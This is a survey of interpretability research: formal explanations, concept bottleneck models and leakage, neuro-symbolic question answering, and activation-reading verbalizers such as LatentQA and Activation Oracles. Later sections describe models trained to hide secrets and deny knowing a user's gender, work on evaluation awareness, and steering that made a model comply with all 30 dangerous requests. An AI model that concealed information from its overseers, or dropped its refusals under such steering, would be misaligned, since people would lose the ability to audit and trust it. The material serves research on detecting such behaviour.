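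*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) also uses the weaker guarantee and leaves out images whose classification is safe without fixing any pixel. Its method is faster because it frees many pixels at once. It can't test each pixel separately and free all that pass, because pixels that are safe to free alone may not be safe to free together. In the neuron example, freeing either b or c is safe, but freeing both is not. FAME therefore limits the total amount by which the freed inputs could lower the score. The applicant's score is 1 above the threshold, and freeing b or c could lower it by 1 each, while freeing a could lower it by 2, so the method can free only b or c. In a real network, it computes a cautious upper limit on how much freeing each pixel could lower the score and frees as many pixels as the total allows. It then recomputes the limits and repeats.

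On a convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME took 7.4 seconds per image, compared with 185 for VERIX+, the leading earlier method, and its explanations averaged 322 features instead of 338. On one of the four networks tested, however, FAME's explanations were larger. The guarantee always holds, but an explanation may include pixels it doesn't need because the limits are cautious.

Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to ResNet-2B, a small residual network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, and they believe these are the first formal explanations for a network of that complexity. The limits get looser as networks get deeper, and exact methods that could tighten the result are currently too slow for ResNet-2B. The networks behind chatbots are several orders of magnitude larger. Faster verification tools will probably narrow the gap, but the explanations may be hard to use even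 where they can be computed, since those for the smaller networks already include hundreds of features.

### Querying a simpler model instead

One response is to query a simpler model that imitates the network. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) does this with decision trees for tabular data. The tree may be the model the user cares about, or a surrogate trained to reproduce a network's decisions, either everywhere or near one input.

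ReasonX turns each path through a decision tree into a set of linear constraints and lets users add their own, even if they know only part of the input. For example, suppose a tree classifies water as liquid if the room temperature plus the heat from a heater lies between 0 and 100 degrees. If the user specifies only that the room is at −10 degrees, the answer is that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. Every answer is itself a set of constraints, so the user can include it in the next question. Few other explanation tools let users build on answers this way, which is much closer to how people query a database.

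With a surrogate, however, the answers are exact only for the tree. State and colleagues say that their method applies to other models only if the tree is faithful enough, and Boumazouza and colleagues make the same point about surrogates in general.

A surrogate tree that accepts an applicant when a and b are both 1 agrees with the neuron on seven of the eight possible inputs, including (1,1,1). For that applicant, the tree yields one abductive explanation, {a,b}, and a proof, correct for the tree, that owning a house is necessary. This is false for the neuron, which would accept her without a house because of her repaid loan. The single disagreement, at (1,0,1), reverses the answer. Surrogates are especially unreliable for questions about necessity because the answers depend on every completion, while a surrogate's accuracy is an average, usually estimated from a sample. A bank could still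 use such a tree to look for suspicious patterns and then check each one on the network, but it should not give the tree's proof to the applicant as a fact about her decision.

### Whether "what does the model believe?" can be a formula

These languages have symbols for inputs, outputs and neurons, but none for belief. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot believes its user is over 40. She could write a formula about behaviour, which is true if the model gives an age above 40 in response to every question on a fixed list. She could write a probe as a formula about activations, which is true if a particular weighted sum of the values at one layer exceeds a threshold. Or she could write a formula about causes, which is true if replacing those values with ones from a conversation with a teenager would change the model's recommendations.

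Each formula has a definite answer, but the answers may differ, since a model can contain information that it neither reports nor uses. Supporters of formal languages can fairly say that writing the formulas exposed an ambiguity in the original question. But logic cannot settle which formula deserves the word "believes", because that depends on what the researcher wants to predict or prevent, and on experiments that show whether the weighted sum tracks the user's age at all. If the probe is wrong about one user in ten, evaluating its formula exactly will give wrong answers for those same users.

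FO(SUM) also cannot exactly describe the attention step in an ordinary transformer, because that step uses exponentials and the language can only add, multiply and divide. Grohe and colleagues list other activation functions and other architectures among their open problems. They imagine treating language models as data sources alongside ordinary databases, and they suspect that prompts in ordinary language would be a poor way to connect the two. A program could translate ordinary questions into formal operations, but it would have to choose among the same three formulas. Designers could settle part of the matter earlier by building a network with a unit for the user's age that a formula could refer to.

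## Networks built to be questioned: concept layers and modules

Some researchers decide before training which intermediate quantities people will want to ask about, such as the user's age. They give each one its own place in the network and make the network compute its output from them.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a radiologist using a network to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. She might ask whether the network classified the joint space as too narrow, or whether its grade would change if she told it that the x-ray shows a bone spur. A standard network has no unit for either concept. A probe might recover them, but when Koh and colleagues tried this on a network that identifies birds, the probes got 9% of the birds' attributes wrong, compared with 3% for a network trained to predict those attributes. Even an accurate probe wouldn't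 tell the radiologist how to change the network's representation of the bone spur without changing anything else.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that tools applied after training look for a structure the network was not trained to have. To build that structure in, however, someone must choose the concepts and label the training data with them.

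### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x into a short list of concept values. The second, f, computes the prediction from that list alone:

prediction = f(g(x)).

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the parts. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

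error in the prediction + λ × error in the concepts,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With λ close to zero, the result is an ordinary network with concept names attached to one of its layers.

Suppose g outputs values between 0 and 1 for a bone spur (s), a narrowed joint space (n) and calcification (k), and f is a weighted sum:

score = 1.5s + 1.0n + 0.5k.

The network predicts severe arthritis if the score exceeds 1.5. For one x-ray, g outputs s = 0.9, n = 0.6 and k = 0.2, so the score is 1.35 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.05 and the prediction is "severe". The radiologist can see that the spur contributed about two thirds of the score. She looks again, decides that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image, and sets s to 0. The score falls to 0.7 and the prediction changes to "not severe".

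This is concept correction, which the literature usually calls intervention. It also answers a "what if" question by showing that the network would not have predicted severe arthritis without the spur. As Koh and colleagues stress, this answer about the network doesn't show whether removing a real spur would help the patient.

On the knee x-rays, which had labels for ten concepts, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The joint and sequential models had an average error (root mean square) of 0.418 on a four-level scale, slightly better than the standard network's 0.441. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the error to about 0.3. The bottleneck did reduce accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes as concepts. The standard network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, the joint model 19.9% and the independent model 24.0%.

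The corrections in these experiments came from existing labels rather than from users, so the gains in practice could be smaller. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar test on a system that describes an image in words and then classifies the description. Adding one concept to the description raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the system most often got wrong. But the researchers chose each concept from those belonging to the correct class, which a user who doesn't yet know the class could not do.

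### Concept leakage

All of this assumes that the value labelled "narrowed joint space" carries information only about the joint space. Joint training can reward the network for encoding other information in that value too.

Suppose older patients are more likely to have severe arthritis, but age is not one of the three concepts. For patients with a narrowed joint, the network could learn to output n = 0.95 if they are older and n = 0.55 if they are younger. Both values count as a correct "yes" because they are above 0.5, so the concept accuracy is perfect even though f now receives information about the patient's age through n.

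Correcting a concept value can then make the prediction wrong. For a younger patient with s = 0.2, n = 0.55 and k = 1, the score is 0.3 + 0.55 + 0.5 = 1.35, and the network correctly predicts "not severe". The radiologist agrees that the joint is narrow and sets n to 1, which raises the score to 1.8 and changes the prediction to "severe". Her input was true, but it overwrote the information about the patient's age that n also carried.

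Researchers call this concept leakage, and it is hard to detect from the usual scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes two models trained on images of simple 3D shapes. Both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the final task. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model's task accuracy stayed perfect and the other's fell to about 33%. The only difference in training was that the second model's λ was ten times lower. Koh and colleagues saw a milder version in 2020, when a knee model with a low λ got slightly worse at its task after they corrected its concepts.

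Parisini and colleagues propose measuring leakage directly. Let H(y) be the uncertainty about the answer y, and let I(c, y) be the amount by which knowing a concept c reduces it. If ĉ is the network's value for that concept, the leakage score is

I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y),

or zero if the difference is negative. One of their examples has two yes-or-no concepts, and the answer is "yes" if either is present. If the concepts are independent and each is present half the time, knowing the first one truly removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer. If the network's value for it removes all the uncertainty, the leakage score is 0.62. A companion score measures what the concept values reveal about one another. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the first score and the accuracy lost under correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so it is a useful warning but not a substitute for trying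 the corrections.

That score covers one concept at a time. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) instead estimates how much the whole list of predicted concepts reveals about the answer beyond what the true concepts reveal, so it includes information spread over several concepts.

A low λ is only one cause of leakage. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed some of the concepts a task needed. They also found more leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons when the output layer was a weighted sum but the true relationship was more complicated. The second result is awkward because designers choose weighted sums to make explanations easy to read.

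### The cost of preventing leakage

The most direct remedy is a hard bottleneck, which rounds every concept to 0 or 1 and trains the two parts separately. Rounding turns both 0.55 and 0.95 into 1, which removes the information about the patient's age. The opposite approach, representing each concept by a whole vector, tends to increase leakage because a vector has a lot of room for other information, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

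The remedy reduces accuracy more when the concepts don't cover everything the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) kept only 22 concepts for the bird task. An independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 unlabelled units alongside the concepts identified 73.3%.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign and that incomplete concepts are normal in practice. The 73.3% model was trained with an extra penalty for wrong predictions made after the true concepts had replaced the predicted ones. This encourages the network to take information about a concept from that concept's unit and use the other units for whatever is missing. The model predicted the concepts almost as well as the non-leaky one, and its accuracy improved when its concepts were corrected. On average, 4.3 of a species' five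 largest weights matched the non-leaky model's, compared with 4.45 between two non-leaky models trained from different random starts and 2.0 for a leaky model without the penalty.

Parisini and colleagues would not accept this for high-risk uses. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model encodes that information in its concept values without showing it, a clinician cannot supervise the decision. They advise against using a concept-based model for a task when the concepts are insufficient and nobody can label more.

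Espinosa Zarlenga has the better case on correction, since few people would want a model that is wrong more than half the time. The case on explanation is weaker, because matching the five largest weights doesn't show how much 500 small ones contribute together. The leaky model was also right, and the non-leaky one wrong, on at least a quarter of all the photographs, and for those birds a list of named concepts probably omits what made the difference. Keeping the unlabelled information in separate units at least lets a user see how much of a prediction depended on it.

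### Turning a question into a program

Concept layers use the same intermediate quantities for every input, whereas neuro-symbolic question answering builds new intermediate steps for each question. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) use one network to turn an image into a list of objects and their properties, and another to turn a question into a program. Ordinary code then runs the program on the list.

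Suppose an image contains, from left to right, a red cube (1), a blue cube (2), a red cylinder (3), a red cube (4), a grey sphere (5) and another red cube (6). The question is "How many red cubes are left of the sphere?" In a notation like that of *FALCON* (2022), a later system of this type, the program is

Count(Filter(Filter(Relate(Filter(Scene(), sphere), left), cube), red)).

It runs from the inside out:

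| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Scene: list all objects | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Filter: keep spheres | 5 |
| Relate: find objects to the left | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Filter: keep cubes | 1, 2, 4 |
| Filter: keep red objects | 1, 4 |
| Count | 2 |

A user can check any line. If the vision network had mistaken object 4 for a cylinder, the answer would have been 1, and the user could have seen the mistake in the fourth line. Each step does what its name says because a programmer wrote it. Errors can only come from the object list or the translation of the question, and people can inspect both.

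Yi and colleagues reached 99.8% accuracy on CLEVR, a standard dataset of such scenes. CLEVR suits the method unusually well. *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (2022) explains that every image comes with a full description of its objects, and that the dataset's makers constructed its questions from programs. Nobody can list every object and property in an ordinary photograph.

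*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) relaxes the method by having each step pass on a probability for every object instead of a definite set, so the system can learn what "cube" looks like from questions and answers alone. Neural module networks go further and make each step a small trained network, or module. They can work on photographs and text, but a module's name, such as "filter", describes only what the designer hoped it would learn.

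### Whether modules do what their names say

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules do the jobs they are named for. In one example, the sentence "All the dogs are black" becomes a program that finds the dogs, filters for the black ones, and checks whether the two counts are equal. For an image with a black dog and a dog of another colour, a basic module network correctly answered "false". But its "find dogs" module had missed one of the dogs because it was doing part of the filter's job, so asking the network where the dogs were would have produced a wrong answer.

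To measure how common this is, researchers had people mark the regions that each module should select in 536 examples from a dataset of photographs and sentences. The researchers gave the networks correct programs, so any failure came from the modules. They scored the selections with F1, which combines the share of selected regions that are right with the share of right regions that the module selects. The most accurate module network answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, almost as many as a network without modules (71.7%). The module network's F1 was 0.11, while the best possible score with the available regions was 0.89.

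The cause resembles that of concept leakage. Training rewarded the final answer, and a flexible counting module could look at the image and do the work of the modules before it. Subramanian and colleagues made three changes:

- They replaced the counting module with one that sees only the selected regions' probabilities and overlaps.
- They trained the "find" and "filter" modules beforehand on images with labelled objects.
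- They hid the rest of the sentence from each module. In "red car", the vector for "car" normally carries some information about "red", so a module looking for cars may find only the red ones.

Together these raised F1 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by a modest two and a half percentage points, to 68.7%. The modules were still often wrong, especially about unusual objects. The average score was 0.71 for finding dogs and 0.05 for finding safety pins.

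The effect on accuracy was different for questions about text. Training some modules on their own intermediate answers made them more faithful and slightly raised the answer score, from 65.3 to 65.7. In a separate comparison, the researchers removed a module that could skip the program and extract an answer directly. The remaining modules became more faithful, but the answer score fell from 63.5 to 60.8 because the removed module had been helping with questions that the others couldn't express.

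### Concept layers in language models

A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier, and nobody could label enough text by hand. Madsen and colleagues built an automatic labelling system for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. The system tagged more than a trillion tokens with about 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad topics to tone.

A concept layer sits between the transformer and the model's output. It splits the transformer's final vector into three parts:

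vector = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The unnamed concepts are directions the model learns without labels, and they outnumber the named ones three to one. The score for each possible output token is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so it splits into the same three parts. The word "goal" might get 3.0 from named concepts such as "sports", 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder, for a total of 5.0.

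The split is exact, as Madsen and colleagues say, because they define the remainder as whatever the concepts leave over. The parts would add up even if the concept values were random, so exactness alone doesn't show that the split is useful. That depends on how large the remainder is and whether the concept names are right.

On average, the concept layer, including its unnamed concepts, accounts for 87.6% of the scores' total size. In the "goal" example it would be 90%, although the named concepts supply only 60%. The researchers also tried removing the remainder, which would bring the figure to 100%, but this weakened the model enough that they kept the remainder.

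A language model rated how well each concept's label matched the words the concept promoted most strongly, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. Leakage could still go unnoticed. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a "sports" concept also carries information about gender. The split would correctly predict the effect of turning "sports" down, but the label would describe only part of the information in the concept. Early in training, they limited leakage by often replacing the model's own concept predictions with the labelled concepts. They later phased this out because no labels are available when people use the model.

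Correcting or steering the model through its concepts was harder than the design suggests. After the main training run, roughly a third of concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. After they trained the model to respond to added concepts, steering's score rose from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines fluency with the presence of the concept. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before that extra training.

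The loss of ability caused by a concept layer is hard to isolate. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, but those models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute and used different data. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data, and report a small loss that doesn't grow with scale. That comparison is fairer, but the concept layer made up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters and only 4% of Steerling-8B's. The smallest concept models were therefore unusually inefficient, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it probably is.

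Even a perfect concept layer would explain only the last step of a prediction. It could show that "sports" raised the score for "goal", but not how the transformer detected that the text was about sports. And users can ask by name only about concepts that someone listed before training.

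## Models trained to answer questions about activations

Unlike a concept layer, a verbalizer (a language model that reads the target model's activations) accepts any question a person can type.

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) took the idea from visual question answering, in which a model learns to answer questions about pictures. Such a model receives a picture as numbers, and an activation is also a list of numbers, so a language model might learn to read activations too. Karvonen and colleagues add that training on enough kinds of question should produce a model that can answer new kinds. In a post for Anthropic, they hope verbalizers can serve as probes "on demand". An ordinary probe needs labelled examples and a training run for each new property, whereas a verbalizer would need only a new question.

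### Reading activations without any training

Language models can answer questions about activations to a limited extent without being trained to do so. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) copies a vector from one run of a model into another. To find out what a model has computed at the word "CEO" in a sentence, a researcher runs the model on the sentence and saves the vector at that word from one layer. She then runs the model on a second prompt, which lists a few unrelated words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and ends with a question mark. At a chosen layer, she replaces the question mark's vector with the saved one and lets the run continue. The pattern in the prompt leads the model to put the content of the vector into words.

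Another prompt, "The capital of X is", tests whether the model can name the capital when a country's vector replaces X. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also applied the method to the vector for the last word of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. Vectors from the earliest layers produced text about Great Britain, later ones produced text about the Great Depression, and still later ones produced text about Alexander. On twelve tests of factual and commonsense knowledge, the method significantly beat trained probes on six and did about as well on five.

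A correct answer shows that the second run could produce the information from the vector, but not necessarily that the vector contained it. The layers after the patch may add knowledge, such as the name of a capital. But the vector is the second run's only source of information about the original sentence, because the second prompt doesn't include that sentence.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, use a similar trick. They put the vector where a message would normally go and start the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message". One difficulty is that language models keep writing. If the vector stands for Mount Everest, the model may write "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", and the reader can't tell whether the vector had anything to do with tourism. Chen and colleagues therefore give each word a relevancy score:

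P(word | vector, words so far) − P(word | words so far).

Suppose "Mount" has a probability of 0.90 with the vector and 0.01 without it. Its score is 0.89, so the word came from the vector. The preceding words already make the ending "attraction" likely, so its probability might be 0.80 with the vector and 0.78 without it, which gives a score of only 0.02.

To test accuracy, Chen and colleagues had Llama 2 70B read descriptions of a text-adventure world and used the method to choose between two possible states of an object. The answers were correct 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. A linear probe needed about 100 training examples to do as well.

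Pan and colleagues consider both methods brittle. A model's early layers normally receive vectors that represent words, but a vector from the middle of the network is quite different. Training a verbalizer on these middle-layer vectors lets it adapt to them.

### LatentQA and its training data

In LatentQA, the target model receives an instruction, and the verbalizer learns to answer questions about that instruction from the target model's activations. For example, the instruction might be "Imagine you are a pirate", the user's message "What color is the sky?" and the reply "It be blue, matey". The question for the verbalizer is how the assistant will speak, and the prepared answer is "Like a pirate".

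The vector at the word "pirate" contains the word itself, so the verbalizer could copy it without learning to read anything the model has computed from it. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues leave out the instruction's vectors for many examples and supply only those from the user's message, or from the message and the reply. The question about the sky doesn't mention pirates, but attention has already brought information about the instruction into the question's vectors.

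The dataset has 16,732 examples. The instruction supplies information in 8,703 of them, sets a goal in 4,670, and describes a persona in 3,359. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the questions and answers. Some questions are about what the instruction was, and others are about what follows from it. For instance, if the instruction was to express despair through paradoxes, a question might be how the model would respond to a user who asks about hope.

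o1-preview also wrote the instructions, messages and replies, because it followed instructions more reliably than the target model did. At the ICLR conference in 2026, the abstract of *LatentQA* called the answers "pseudo-labels", which seems fair, since the target may not have behaved as they describe.

Pan and colleagues call their training method Latent Interpretation Tuning. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, in most experiments Llama 3 8B. Its prompt consists of dummy tokens followed by the question, and vectors from the target's layer 15 replace the dummy tokens' vectors at layer 0. Training then adjusts a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, to increase

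log P(answer | activations, question).

Reading from a middle layer and writing to layer 0 generalised best of the 25 combinations tested. Pan and colleagues suggest that the middle layers contain the most meaning, and that writing to layer 0 gives the verbalizer the most layers in which to process the activations.

In the main test, the target model pretended to be one of 25 scientists while it answered ordinary requests. The verbalizer received only activations from the user's messages and answered questions such as what the assistant's most famous discovery was. GPT-4 then used those answers to pick a scientist from the list, and it was right 92% of the time. That was 18.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4's accuracy when it read the whole conversation, and 77.3 points higher than SelfIE's. In one conversation, the target was playing Claude Shannon and hinted that it was a codebreaker.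 That clue fits Alan Turing just as well, so the text alone could not show which scientist it was.

The verbalizer beat GPT-4 because the activations contained information from an instruction that GPT-4 never saw. This makes the task a good test of whether a verbalizer can recover hidden information. But a name in a hidden instruction is still input text, so the verbalizer can recover it without reading any conclusion the model reached itself.

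The other main test gave the verbalizer the vectors for a phrase such as "the World Cup winner Italy" and asked for a related fact, in this case Italy's currency. Averaged over six kinds of fact, the verbalizer was right 70% of the time, compared with 38% for probes trained on each task and 32% for Patchscopes. The probes were more accurate on one task, naming the position an athlete plays. As with Dallas and Texas, though, a verbalizer that recovers only "Italy" from the vectors can supply "euro" from general knowledge.

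On the test with scientists, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 12%, one with 3 billion scored 88%, and the one with 8 billion scored 92%. The target and verbalizer grew together, so the improvement may come from richer activations in the target as well as from the verbalizer reading them better.

### Steering a model through the verbalizer

The same verbalizer can change a model's behaviour. For any activation v, it assigns a probability to the answer "Like a pirate". Calculus gives the small change to v that would raise this probability fastest, so one can repeat the step

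v ← v + η · ∇ log P("Like a pirate" | v, "How will the assistant speak?"),

where ∇ is the direction of steepest increase with respect to v and η is a small step size. The user writes the desired behaviour as a question and an answer and needs no examples of it. In practice, Pan and colleagues carry the calculation one stage further back and adjust the target's weights, so that the model keeps the behaviour without the verbalizer.

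When steered to express love for the Golden Gate Bridge, Llama 3 8B brought up the bridge in reply to a question about the colour of the sky. Another experiment used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they express a stereotype. The model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 64.3% of pairs before steering and 60.9% afterwards, where 50% would be neutral. In a third experiment, the model gave harmful answers to none of 30 dangerous requests before steering, and to all 30 after it was steered towards the personas of a rogue biologist, hacker and chemist.

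Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer may give unfounded answers, since there is no ground truth for activations, and they cite the steering results as a reason to trust it. Those results do show that the verbalizer has learned which changes in the activations go with which behaviour. But steering alters the model until the verbalizer's answer becomes true, whereas reading requires the verbalizer to be right about an unaltered model. A verbalizer that works well for steering could therefore still be poor at reading.

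### How an Activation Oracle works

Karvonen and colleagues keep the basic design but train on much more varied data. They made Activation Oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. The description below applies to the first three, because the Claude version differs in several details.

The researchers run text through the target model and save its vectors at one or more tokens. In training, the vectors come from layers a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network, and in testing from the halfway layer. The oracle then receives a prompt containing the layer number, a question mark as a placeholder token for each saved vector, and the question. For three vectors from a film review, the prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

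At the oracle's layer 1, the researchers add a saved vector to each placeholder's vector. If h is the placeholder's vector, v is the saved one and |·| means length, the result is

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|.

For example, suppose h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 10). The length of h is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the length of v is 10. Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), and multiplying by the length of h gives (0, 5), so h′ = (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9).

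A v of (0, 1000) would give the same result, because the oracle receives the direction of the target's vector but not its length. Every added vector has the same length as the placeholder's own vector, so the oracle can accept vectors from any layer, or the difference between two vectors, without further adjustment.

Adding the vector also prevented a problem that arose when the researchers replaced the placeholder's vector at layer 1, where the activation vectors grew 100,000 times longer during training. Using layer 1 instead of layer 0, which Pan and colleagues had used, mattered only for Llama, where it raised scores by 1% to 11%.

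The oracle is the target model with a LoRA adapter attached. Training therefore needs only one copy of the network, which produces the activations with the adapter switched off and learns to answer questions about them with it switched on.

Researchers now use oracles for questions that would be hard to write as a formula. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks one, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and compares the oracle's scores for the words "evaluation" and "deployment". It also asks with the two words swapped and averages the results, because a language model may favour whichever option comes last. The question can be asked without choosing among the possible meanings of "believes", so it is unclear which one the resulting number measures.

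### A million training examples

The training data comes in three sets:

| Training set | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which words came before (or after) these activations? |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Hidden instructions, from LatentQA | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |

Context prediction needs no labels, because the answer is in the surrounding text. Half of that text comes from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. Karvonen and colleagues compare the role of context prediction to that of pre-training, in which language models learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text before they are trained on specific tasks.

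The classification set combines seven existing datasets on topics such as sentiment, verb tense and whether one sentence implies another. Two thirds of its examples give the oracle only one vector. If it had vectors for the whole text, it could often reconstruct the words and classify those, a shortcut called text inversion.

Training takes little compute by the standards of the field. It took 10 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics chip, for Qwen3-8B, 12 hours for Gemma 2 9B, and 90 chip-hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. Other groups have reused the recipe on newer models. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) applied it to Qwen3.6-27B, using about a million examples and 36 hours on one B200 chip. In that model, three quarters of the layers that combine information across tokens use a newer mechanism instead of ordinary attention. The original code attached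 no adapters to that mechanism, and training did not work properly until the researchers added them.

An oracle uses more compute to answer a question than a probe does, because it runs a whole language model once for every token of its answer. Answering also takes more compute than producing the activation did.

### Finding secrets

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained in 2025 to keep secrets. Cywiński and colleagues had already tried to extract the secrets with white-box tools, which use a model's internals (for example, sparse autoencoders and steering), and with black-box tools, which use only its inputs and outputs.

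Each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B was trained to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so each model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give. The researchers told the model to reveal the word, which it did not do, and collected the activations from that prompt. They then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best white-box method.

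With 21% accuracy, the oracle is not much use alone. But there are thousands of possible words, and the oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, never on those from a model with a secret. The researchers also measured the 21% using vectors for the whole prompt, to keep the tests consistent. The oracle did better on this task with only the vector at the start of the model's reply.

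A second group of Gemma models gives advice that fits a user of one gender while denying that it knows the user's gender. The oracle also beat the earlier methods on these models.

The third test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that receives an encoded instruction along with each question and follows it without revealing it. Unlike the other two secrets, this one is in the prompt. The oracle recovered 59% of these hidden instructions, against 52% for the best white-box method. This was the only test on which a black-box method beat the oracle. That method wrote the start of a user message, such as "The secret is", and had the model finish it.

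The oracle saves effort more clearly than it improves accuracy. The earlier methods used pipelines of up to four steps, which Cywiński and colleagues had tuned by hand for each task. For the oracle, the researchers wrote two questions per task and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts.

### Describing how two models differ

The last of the four main tests concerns what fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, has changed in a model. Karvonen and colleagues made six models by fine-tuning each of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B in three ways: to give bad medical advice, to give risky financial advice, or to encourage risk-taking in extreme sports. Half of each model's fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, to make the change harder to spot.

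They asked both the original and the fine-tuned model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then subtracted one model's activations from the other's at the first ten tokens. This cancels much of what the two runs share, so the difference should reflect the fine-tuning more than the joke. They injected these differences into the oracle and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The oracle had trained on activations, not on differences between them, but it still mentioned finance when the fine-tuned model had learned to give risky financial advice.

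An AI agent based on GPT-5 read ten of the oracle's descriptions and, in some versions of the test, also questioned the two models. It then wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning, which a second language model graded from 1 to 5. The average grade was about 2, which means that the agent had identified the topic but had not detected that anything was wrong with the advice. An earlier method, the Activation Difference Lens, also scored about 2 but required tuning on roughly 100 trial outputs for each task. Both methods scored slightly higher than an agent with no access to the activations.

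This test could hardly distinguish between the better methods. A score above 2 requires noticing that the model is misaligned or that something about it is off, but five of the six models behaved almost normally outside their narrow topic, so 2 was close to the highest achievable score.

In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles match or exceed the best white-box method on all four tests and the best method of any kind on three. Of those three, the oracles tie on the fine-tuning test and clearly win on the secret-word and user-gender tests, both with Gemma 2 9B.

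Karvonen and colleagues point out that each of these models has one narrow change, whereas commercial models go through much broader training. The tests also require a clean original model. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found that an oracle becomes unreliable at detecting an unwanted behaviour if the model it was trained on already had that behaviour. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) investigates such "blind spots" by comparing oracles that differ only in whether their training activations came from the original Qwen3-8B or from a version with a secret word. An auditor who has no earlier version of the suspect model to train an oracle on could face this problem.

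### What the extra training data adds

Karvonen and colleagues argue that training on varied data makes a model's answers generalize. To test this, they compared an untrained model with models trained on the hidden instructions alone, on those plus the classification data, and on all three datasets. Training on all three did best in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best result in the other two. The tests included seven kinds of classification missing from the training data, such as identifying a text's language, and questions about invented people whose details the target model had learned through fine-tuning.

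Adding datasets also adds examples, so the researchers ran a further comparison on Qwen3-8B with the total fixed at 400,000. A mixture with 60% context prediction beat one containing only hidden instructions and classification on most measures, despite having far fewer question-and-answer examples. This suggests that variety helps even when the number of examples stays the same, though training on the full million gave better results still.

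Varied training data helps more in some cases than in others. On the three secret-keeping tests, an oracle trained on the hidden instructions alone was already within the margin of error of the best earlier white-box methods. But its results depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. It scored 91% on the user's gender with the best learning rate and only 65% with the second best. An oracle trained on the broader mixture was much less sensitive to the learning rate. For Qwen3-8B, the extra data made a larger difference to scores.

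These results support the view that a verbalizer can learn a general skill instead of a list of tasks. They don't show how far the skill extends, because researchers can only score questions whose answers they already know. In their post for Anthropic, Karvonen and colleagues raise a related worry, using the example of an Irish user. The target model's activations may encode several clues about the user even if the model never inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle could use those clues to infer the user's nationality itself, and its answer would then misdescribe the target even though it is true of the user. A simple probe is less likely to make this mistake because it can do little reasoning.

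An oracle answers only the questions it is asked, whereas a sparse autoencoder can, in principle, list everything in an activation, including things nobody thought to look for.

### Better oracles and AObench

By early 2026, users of these oracles were reporting vague or false answers. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a critique from March, attributed the problems more to the training data than to any fundamental limit and recommended training on the target model's own reasoning. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) did this and made three other changes, working mainly with Qwen3-8B.

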